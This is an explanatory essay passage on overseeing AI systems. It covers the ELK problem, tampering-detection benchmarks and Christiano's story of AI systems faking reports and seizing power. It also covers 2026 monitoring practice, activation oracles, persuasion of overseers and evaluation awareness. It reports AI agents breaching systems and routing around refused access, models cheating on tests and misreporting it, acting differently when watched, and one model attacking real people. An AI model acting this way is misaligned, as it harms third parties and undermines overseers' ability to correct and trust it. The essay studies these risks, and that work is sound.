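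In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave $274,000 to 56 of them, but it had a counterexample to each of the main types. One type relied on the fact that the vault can look the same on camera with or without the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answers in both cases, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn that reward by inventing random details consistent with the video.

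These counterexamples, like the ones about sensors, show only that a method could fail. In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was about a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case. A method that only has to work on the AI systems people build would be easier to find, though its developers would need some way to tell that it had worked.

### Tests of tampering since 2023

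*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how well such methods work. It contains four collections of text examples, one of them based on the vault. Each vault example is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a list. A "robber" and a "protector" then run code, and three measurements check the list for something shiny, something hard, and the word "Diamond". In one example the robber removes the diamond, but a hard rock passes the hardness check and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always pass.

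The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector that could separate cases where everything was fine from cases where every measurement had been faked. They never showed it a correctly labelled fake. They compared each detector with simple baselines and with a model trained on the true answers, which served as a ceiling. The table gives the accuracy of the measurement predictions as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

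| Collection | Training examples | Accuracy in predicting single measurements | Detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.97 | Four methods clearly beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 3,825 | 0.92 | Three methods beat them, but remained far from perfect |
| Properties of edited texts | 5,313 | 0.84 | The best method beat them, but fell short of the ceiling |
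| Correctness of short programs | 113,560 | 0.77 | No method improved much on them |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the vault, writing in one passage that four methods come close to the ceiling and in another that none do. Across the collections, the most successful method used tampering that had faked only some of the measurements. For example, if the list contains something shiny but nothing hard, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell such inconsistent cases from cases they trusted. The probe often also recognised tampering that had faked all three measurements.

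This gives some support to the reply that more sensors would help, because it is harder to fool several sensors than one without a slip, and a detector can learn from slips what tampering looks like. The researchers designed the probe for cases where failed tampering leaves evidence, but the collections of edited texts and short programs contained no strong evidence of this. The probe still beat the baselines on the edited texts, but not on the programs. Christiano had described an extreme case with no slips to learn from. An AI installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any imperfect version of its plan then stops the AI, so half-finished tampering never appears.

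The models in these tests were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and none of them was trying to avoid detection. Later studies have looked more directly at what models leave out. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while they were still being written. All 19 models registered the change, rating the text after it as less probable, but almost none reported any interference. Models that did mention something odd attributed it to a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. In 2021, ARC had to imagine a gap between what a model registers and what it reports. Researchers can now measure that gap, though these models had no evident reason to hide anything.

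*Seamless Deception* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary models from models made to hide particular knowledge, using short stories that both groups wrote on unrelated subjects. An outside auditor could use this test because it doesn't require access to a model's internals. But larger models concealed their knowledge better, so auditors who can see only a model's answers may find concealment harder to detect as models grow.

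## An automated economy that builds its own inspectors

In 2021 Christiano published a short story that extends the vault problem from one AI system and one diamond to a whole economy, in which AI systems run the factories, the investment funds, the armies and eventually the inspections. Each system looks for actions whose results people will approve of afterwards. The story ends with people dead or powerless while all the reports are good, and no system needs to hate people for this to happen.

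In Christiano's story, AI is somewhat harder to align than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales, meaning he thought there was an 80 to 90 per cent chance on each that events would be less extreme. He did not offer the story as a forecast and gave no probability for the whole of it. All three together can't be more likely than any one of them, though he thought many variants would end in much the same way.

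### From judging results to trusting reports

At first the boom makes sense to people. AI systems design factories, manage savings and plan drone warfare, and before long nobody can judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so people judge by results. Shareholders get their dividends, the widgets sell, and the defended cities survive the war games. At this stage people can still measure almost everything independently. A saver can withdraw her money, and an engineer could work out in six months why a robot has a particular joint. People leave such facts unchecked because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort.

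Then AI systems begin to take part in fraud. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report strong quarterly results despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it and make everything look fine. Checks outside the cheater's control can expose each of these frauds, as when the client asks for her money back, someone corrects the audit, or a satellite photographs the city. People then train their AI systems on the corrected figures, with a large penalty for any fraud discovered, and the crude frauds stop.

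People audit the auditors and back up each camera with a hundred others. The economy fills with factories that make parts for other factories. Drones can now attack people without being traced to their owners, so cities install automated defences, and governments adopt liability rules that depend on surveillance and bookkeeping nobody can follow. People know that the rules work because few people are getting hurt. They can still count the dead, walk into a factory, or shut the whole system down while experts study the idle machines. But a country that shut its system down alone would give up its military position. The purpose of a given machine has therefore become inaccessible to that country, although an international halt would make it merely unmonitored again.

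The next barrier is technical. By now AI systems have designed and installed most of the sensors and the network that carries their readings. More cameras from the same builder add little, as does running the same AI reviewer twice. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the builder left the same flaw in every camera, installing a thousand more would not lower that chance.

People who take a factory apart at this stage find machines that they can trace through the supply chain but can't explain. To learn whether the factory makes widgets or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, which training has shaped to ensure that nobody ever reports trouble. Some AI auditors never find a problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always find one but can never demonstrate it in a way people understand. Neither answer depends on what the factory makes, so people learn nothing about the factory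 from either. Even an overseer with plenty of money can't find out what the factory is for, because the systems being inspected built every instrument that could reveal it. People could recover only by inventing their own instruments, which they do far too slowly to keep up with the automated economy.

In the end AI systems plant flaws in the remaining sensors, seize the data centres, replace the training records with ones that always show good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano assumes that the safeguards would have prevented any seizure of power visible on camera, so the only failures they let through are those that appear in no report.

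### Why people keep delegating

Many people in the story find their situation frightening, but they carry on, partly because life is good, with beautiful new homes, excellent products and AI tutors, and partly because they fear falling behind rivals who delegate more. The hope that delegation is safe rests on what Christiano calls strategy-stealing, a term borrowed from game theory. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first could make any move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

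*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use however they choose. If so, people who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources and have trustworthy AI should keep about 99 per cent of the influence. They can let their AI systems gather money and security, then decide later what to do with them.

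Hidden facts undermine this idea because people can copy a strategy only if they recognise it. One of the mathematical results behind the idea assumes that the copiers already know the other players' strategies. Suppose an AI system has a plan, A, that leads to many factories, and a counterpart, A*, would lead to just as many and leave people in charge of them. Anyone can count factories, so developers can train an AI system to find plans like A. But if nobody can check who will really be in charge, developers can't train one to find A* rather than a plan that only looks like it.

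Christiano illustrates the problem with steering by checkable facts with a company that makes every decision by A/B test, showing two versions of something to different customers and keeping whichever scores better on an easily checked metric. The company would use up everything it did not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, customers would lose patience, research would stop, nobody good would want to work there, and it would get into trouble with regulators. Real companies avoid this because managers can read the code or call an angry customer, and employees often know what the metrics leave out. People can check assets like these, so at worst they go unmonitored. Christiano worries that superhuman businesses will depend on assets that no person can assess, and that owners who rely on checkable figures will then lose to AI systems that take everything into account. This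 is one of his three conditions for hidden information to become dangerous.

In the comments on the 2019 post, Wei Dai objected that people often can't understand a complex or subtle strategy and so can't steal it. An AI system that defers to its user would also inherit the user's mistakes, which a rival that deferred to nobody could exploit. Christiano answered that users need not understand the strategy. They could want something like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", and leave the AI system to work out which resources matter. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano interpreted a user's wishes narrowly when arguing that such a system was safe and broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano doubted that any ambiguity hid an important problem. But he granted that users can't even tell whether they are in control, so they would have to trust the AI system's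 judgement on this most important question.

Other readers think the assumption is false. An AI system could start a pandemic that harms people and not itself, and people could not reply in kind. People also quarrel and obey laws, and the precautions that make an AI system safe may slow it down. Christiano listed many of these problems himself, and meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and a goal to work towards. Its critics are probably right about the world as it is. That makes hidden influence more worrying, because it removes a reason to think that people can delegate and stay in charge.

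### When bad results arrive in time

According to the good-results reply, any hidden behaviour that matters will show up in the outcomes. The frauds in Christiano's story support this reply. They hurt somebody who could complain, the evidence came from instruments the cheater did not control, and people could still punish and retrain.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model built for long tasks failed in new ways after the company released it to a limited group of its own staff. Tests before deployment had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests, but this corrected only the failures that people had seen. It published the account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

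Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, argues that trial and error can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives one reason patching is risky. Suppose an AI system disables a server, and a person notices and gives it a low score. Training might teach the system to stop misbehaving, or it might teach the system to keep anyone from flagging its misbehaviour. Both lessons avoid the low score, and he does not know which one training would produce. If it is the second, good results after a correction are weak evidence that the correction worked.

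Even accurate evidence can come too late. If AI systems become impossible to shut down after two years and first cause visible harm after three, people will see the harm a year too late to shut them down. Harm can also go unnoticed. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, and it is reportedly spending over $500,000 a day searching old records to find out how far the breaches went. One agent, assigned to summarise public data on medical spending, was refused access to Australia's Medicare website and tried another route. OpenAI is learning about such cases by reading its records, a form of monitoring. Checking the quality of the agents' finished work would not have revealed them.

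The reply fails completely once the reports become unreliable, because people see only a few things around them and rely on reports for the rest. In the story, people know that their treaties work because nobody is dying. One reader asked how they could know even that, since he already depended on news sources for what happened elsewhere. People can still check for themselves that they have food and that their neighbours are alive, but they cannot check a distant factory this way. By the time its weapons affect their neighbours, they may have lost the power to respond.

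Another reader compared the story with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks made a lot of money from products that even their specialists did not fully understand. In that case the bad results did show up, first as missed payments and then as losses in the banks' accounts, and governments still had the power to step in. The crisis partly supports the good-results reply, but it also caused a worldwide recession.

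### Whether people would notice sooner

Several readers of the 2021 story doubted that machines could become so hard to understand. They pointed out that technology is already too complicated for any one person to understand, but somebody understands each layer of it. A car is simple enough that an AI system would struggle to hide a machine gun in the steering wheel, especially if independent suppliers made the parts. The gun would also add weight and cost without improving the system's score. The system would be more likely to remove some part of the frame that no crash test requires, and people would die in accidents they would have survived in a more cautiously designed car.

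This objection is strong for things people use, since investigators can examine the wrecks and add a new crash test. It is weaker for a factory that supplies only other factories, in an economy with no independent suppliers left. Christiano agreed that the key question was whether people could still understand the machinery. He did not think reports on performance and cost would give people the understanding they needed, because efforts to reduce near misses might turn them into full catastrophes.

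Someone else asked why an inspecting AI system would not earn a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano answered that if the inspector could explain the danger in terms people understood, developers would already have trained systems to do so. The story therefore works only if a plan does not look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out every catch, perhaps because only a prohibitively expensive experiment could show what the plan would do. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

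Others expected something else to go wrong first, such as AI-written propaganda driving whole societies mad. One reader thought the least plausible part of the story was how competent society was, and Christiano also suspected that reality would be messier, with widespread fraud and theft by AI systems much earlier. Early chaos would at least be visible, though he thought it might also destroy the means of correcting it. In his later talk, he expected that people would probably get clear experimental evidence of these dangers in advance if they were real. He also thought an international agreement to stop might be the easiest way to avoid the failure in the story.

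The incidents of 2026 fit both his expectation of early warnings and the commenters' view that people notice problems, though often late. Whether people can act on the next warning depends partly on how much checking they still do themselves.

### AI systems that check AI systems in 2026

AI monitors, often based on a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of the agents it uses internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's monitor covered, by the company's own account, about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, and that its reviews arrived about 30 minutes after the event. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week. At both companies, the monitor's risk score can arrive after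 someone has reviewed or merged the code, so it often serves only as a late warning.

The June article covers *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the AI safety organisation SaferAI that describes a scenario close to Christiano's third stage. An agent delivers its code with an explanation, which the human reviewer tends to accept. Over months, code and tests written by agents accumulate and become reviewers' standard for what is normal. If the agents share a blind spot, their tests will have it too and miss the resulting errors. The analysis also cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that its coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and might try to change those safeguards.

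Elsewhere, checking is more often missing than automated. In a survey of about 200 software developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by agents. Only 12 per cent relied on another AI tool to check that code, and 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did. Cost is part of the reason. Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that a bank could not practically store and process every reasoning step and tool call of the agents that handle its new customers. They add that classifiers that check a model's output as it appears can raise the model's running costs by more than 20 per cent.

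People may also be losing the knowledge they would need to do the checking themselves. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. It also cites a study in which agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without an agent.

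In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several AI auditors on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors were set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the best one caught nearly all cases in which an agent cheated to raise its score on a task, and about 80 per cent of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Suppose that an agent hides its abilities in one transcript in 1,000. Out of a million transcripts, the auditor would catch 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flag almost 50,000 good ones, so people would have to read about 63 alerts for each real case they found. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are good for estimating how common misconduct is but unsuitable where people must catch almost every case.

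The agents in these tests were not trying to win over the auditor, but an auditor may be won over even when an agent isn't trying. Hall and Thompson quote METR, which found when investigating the Hugging Face attack that the model GPT-5.6 Sol often sided uncritically with the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also warned that its methods would not have coped if its own AI analysts had been deceptive.

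Outside organisations have begun to check the companies that build and oversee AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access like an employee's, and in November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside it as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the founder of a safety research group, who complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and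 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It will remove confidential information before the assessors publish.

Even with access, outside assessors would also need AI to read records on this scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools than on AI monitors, which a malicious model might suspect and try to deceive. A network log records where data went, regardless of what an agent has written about its intentions, and engineers who understand the equipment can maintain it without AI. According to Inc. Russia, Willison thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been monitoring its network carefully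 enough.

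## The minds of people and of AI systems

A network log shows where an AI agent sent data, but not why. Overseers want to know why because an agent that misread its instructions needs a different correction from one that was trying to escape. People face a similar difficulty with each other. They feel their own pain directly, but can only infer other people's from what those people do and say. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and ask what justifies the belief that other people think and feel at all.

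### Analogy, best explanation and criteria

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument from analogy for other minds in 1865. He knew that his own feelings came between what happened to his body and how he responded. Other people had bodies like his and responded in similar ways, so he inferred that they had similar feelings. The argument's weakness is that it generalises from a single case. Someone who infers fire from smoke has seen many fires, but nobody has checked the inference from a cry to a feeling in anyone except themselves.

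Other philosophers treat minds as the best explanation of behaviour. Alice takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, and no rival account predicts her actions nearly as well. This argument resembles Le Verrier's case for Neptune and doesn't depend on anyone's own feelings. But it only supports the existence of something that causes the behaviour, and doesn't show whether that cause involves any feeling.

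Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein deny that people infer another person's pain from behavior. Children learn the word "pain" from adults who see them fall and cry, so crying after a fall is a criterion for pain, part of what the word means. On this view, people need a special reason to doubt that someone crying after a fall is in pain, such as learning that the person is an actor. Hilary Putnam objected in 1963 by imagining "super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. If they are possible, pain and its signs are different things, even if the signs are usually good evidence.

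The arguments from analogy and from criteria are both weaker for AI systems. A language model lacks the human body that Mill's analogy relied on, and it has learned from human writing to produce the words of people in pain, whether or not it feels anything. The argument from best explanation works better, at least for beliefs and aims. Someone who assumed that the agents attacking Hugging Face wanted to learn how their test's scorer worked could have predicted much of what they did.

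### Experience and disposition

The word "mind" covers both felt experience, such as the painfulness of pain, and dispositions, which include beliefs, aims and tendencies to act. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrated the difference with the idea of a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no experience. If a zombie twin took Alice's place, every physical measurement, including a perfect brain scan, would give the same result. So if zombies are possible, no invention will ever give anyone but Alice access to her experience. Functionalists reply that zombies are impossible, because a state that does everything pain does is pain. On their view, scientists could in principle measure experience. Philosophers have not settled the question.

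Two AI systems with different dispositions will act differently in some situation. For example, one might copy passwords when it thinks nobody is watching, while the other would not. Overseers can create many such situations and observe what the systems do, but they cannot safely create one in which a system has power over them.

Human control of an AI system depends on the system's dispositions. A system that seeks influence is just as dangerous if it feels nothing, so an engineer who wants to stop it doesn't need to know whether it has experiences. Ethics depends much more on experience. The difference between Alice and her zombie twin, which a positivist might call meaningless, is the difference between torturing someone and damaging a machine. Whether people wrong an AI system by switching it off, retraining it or running a thousand copies may depend on whether it feels anything. *Fable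 and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic already includes a welfare assessment in the document it publishes with a new model.

Overseers cannot completely separate the question of what a system experiences from the question of how to control it. If pain makes a creature avoid things, knowing what it feels helps to predict what it will do. Beliefs about experience also affect control, even when they are false. Overseers who think that a system suffers may refuse to shut it down, and a system that wanted to keep running could exploit this by saying that it suffers. A claim about a hidden fact can therefore change what people do even if nobody can check it. The no-contact reply, that what no measurement can reach cannot affect us, does not account for this.

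Ethics may also depend on dispositions. Some philosophers think a being's interests consist in getting what it wants. If they are right, a system with stable aims might have interests without having any feelings. An overseer can do most of what is needed to keep control while these questions remain open, but has to take some view on them before deciding what to do with that control.

### What Alice is thinking

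Christiano's question "What is Alice thinking?" mixes experience with belief. Economists have a good method for measuring some of her beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how it works with people. Suppose Alice privately gives rain tomorrow a probability p and announces a probability x. She receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. On average she can expect

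1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it costs her nothing when x = p. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, announcing 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, while claiming to be certain earns 70 cents. She therefore earns the most on average by reporting what she thinks.

The method needs an event that will settle the bet, so it cannot measure whether Alice is happy. It also assumes that she wants the money more than she wants to mislead, which would be a poor assumption about a spy. In everyday life people rely on intuition. Christiano points out that someone who senses that Alice dislikes them may have no justification except that such hunches have usually been right. A model trained to predict Alice could have much better hunches of the same kind, but developers who trained it to report them might get the instrumental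 policy instead.

A model can apparently change people's minds without reasoning much about them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for working out what someone else knows and wants. A persuader that hasn't worked this out about Alice could still find arguments that usually work on people, much as the candidate's team in Christiano's earlier example found pitches that worked on Bob.

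### When AI changes what overseers want

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured this kind of influence directly. People rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, then were randomly assigned to a live text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, and the AI moved its partners by 8.2 points more. The researchers also held a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks to find unusually persuasive members of the public. The winners moved their partners by 7.2 points, and the AI beat them by 5.6. The AI also out-persuaded expert humans in a study that included coached elite debaters. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard because their bonuses depended on how they did relative to the AI.

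Telling people that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to protect them from being persuaded by it. In another experiment, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages shifted support for policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Some readers saw a label naming AI as the author, and 94.6 per cent of them believed it. Their views moved about one point less than those of readers who saw a label naming a human author, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

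Other results suggest limits to AI persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader, and messages that drew the reader into a conversation, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

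None of these participants was overseeing an AI system, and views about British policy may be easier to shift than an engineer's view of a security risk. But small shifts can decide a close vote. Suppose seven board members rate their support for giving an AI system unsupervised access at 30, 38, 42, 44, 47, 55 and 60, and each votes yes if their rating is above 50. The proposal loses five to two. If conversations with the system raise each rating by 9.74 points, it passes five to two.

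Models may also be willing to make such a case. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would attempt persuasion on topics that included undermining human control. The model did so in nearly every conversation on those topics, though its listeners were other AI models and the test did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

Approval depends on how well what happened matches what people want. It rises just as much when an AI system persuades people to want what it delivered as when it delivers what they already wanted. The board members in the example can still stop the system, but the system now influences whether they want to. Approval is therefore evidence of human control only to the extent that people formed their wishes independently of the system.

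Overseers can use the experimenters' methods to check whether an AI system has influenced what they want. They can write down what they want before they talk to the system, and later compare themselves with similar people who never talked to it. Most influence of this kind is currently unmonitored. It could become inaccessible if almost everyone consults AI systems about almost everything, because no comparison group would be left.

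A measured shift in an overseer's opinion doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, since overseers should change their minds when they learn something. In the first experiment, the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information. To tell learning from manipulation, an overseer would have to check whether the information was true and whether the system left out anything important. One practical test is to have someone independent present the strongest opposing case and see whether the overseer still holds the new opinion.

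### Recording everything and understanding little

Nobody can record the activity of every neuron in a person's brain, but a developer can record every activation in an AI model, meaning every number the model computes between its input and its output. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as perfect low-level access combined with opaque high-level algorithms. Developers can also change any of these numbers and see how the answer changes, or restart the model from exactly the same state as often as they like. They still have difficulty interpreting the numbers, much as astronomers could see the dark lines in starlight decades before anyone could interpret them. Outside auditors often have a more basic problem, since a company may not let them see the activations.

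An easier way to follow a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has said its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its written reasoning remains legible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes.

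Researchers have tried to read an AI system's beliefs from its activations. They train a probe on the activations produced by true and false sentences, then test whether it can tell new true sentences from false ones. Early probes scored over 80 per cent on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

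Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that something inside a model should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

| Requirement | What it demands | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer | On settled questions, "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" |
| Coherence | It gives matching results for reworded and logically related sentences | Probes that did well on simple sentences failed on negated ones |
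| Uniformity | One way of reading it works for cities, numbers and everything else | In one study, truth looked different inside the model for positive and negative statements |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing an answer | Nobody understands the model's overall algorithm, so tests of use are partial |

Overseers can test whether a model uses an internal representation by altering it. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. But a full list of a model's beliefs would not reveal its aims, because accurate beliefs are as useful for lying as for giving honest advice.

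Some sceptics think models have no beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was selected to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and in the process humans came to track the truth in some areas. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may contain nothing that meets their four requirements for belief, in which case they would not find it useful to speak of models' beliefs.

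That would be a problem for anyone building a lie detector, but it would not make the models safer. A system that kept track of its surroundings in many unrelated ways could still find an unguarded server. An overseer could even follow van Fraassen's example and use talk of beliefs to predict what a model will do, without accepting that the beliefs exist.

### Asking one model about another

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried a more flexible method than a probe. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about the activations of another model. In most of their tests, the oracle and the model under examination started as copies of the same model. The procedure has three steps:

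1. Run the suspect model on some text and record its activations.
2. Add each recorded activation v to one of the oracle's own activations h, scaled to the same length, so that h becomes h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
3. Ask the oracle a question, such as what secret word the other model is hinting at.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples, in which the oracles described a model's hidden instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or used only a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters took the equivalent of only ten hours on one high-end chip.

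In one test, 20 models had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. In another, a model followed coded instructions that it had learned never to reveal, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. But in one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that needed no internal access did better than the oracle. The best method of that kind was to make the model continue a message beginning "The secret is".

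Oracles also miss much of what a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues taught several models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and then gave each model only a name. The models could state the facts more than 80 per cent of the time when asked open-ended questions. The oracle recovered about 14 per cent of the facts from the activations of the freely downloadable models and 35 per cent from those of Claude Haiku 3.5. The models' own limitations may explain some of this gap, since they did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

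The oracle often guesses wrong, and because nobody trained it to express doubt, it usually answers even when it has little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as any attentive reader could. It would then resemble the human simulator in the vault, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. The paper improves the oracles by using better training conversations and activations from several layers of the model, and predicts larger gains from a better basic training task.

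An overseer can use such a tool to find leads, as police use anonymous tips. If an oracle outputs a secret word, somebody can check the word by other means. A failure to find anything is much less informative, because the oracle misses most of what is there.

### Models that suspect a test

Friedl and colleagues proved that judging an AI system by its behaviour alone cannot guarantee that it is honest. Overseers still rely heavily on behaviour, but a system's behaviour in a test is informative only if it would act the same way elsewhere. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of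 runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

A model that wonders whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment with Anthropic's models. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

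Suppose a model cheats at the same rates as Fable 5.2, 7 per cent when it recognises a test and 34 per cent when it does not, and recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured rate will be about 10 per cent (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34), while users who never mention a benchmark might see 34 per cent. Testing the model more often will not correct the measured rate.

Looking inside the model helps to some extent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of them, the readings linked a suspicion of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

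It is not obvious which way test awareness changes a model's behavior. OpenAI reported on 3 December that models which reason more about how they are being assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's activations and made it behave more as it would in ordinary use. The paper warns that a probe for test awareness may instead be detecting the format of the prompt. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

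Asking AI models what they did is no substitute for checking. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI says some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

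A model's stated beliefs can also conflict with its actions. During an AISI test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. It is hard to say what such a model believes, but its disposition to attack is clear enough to act on. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thought nothing was real.

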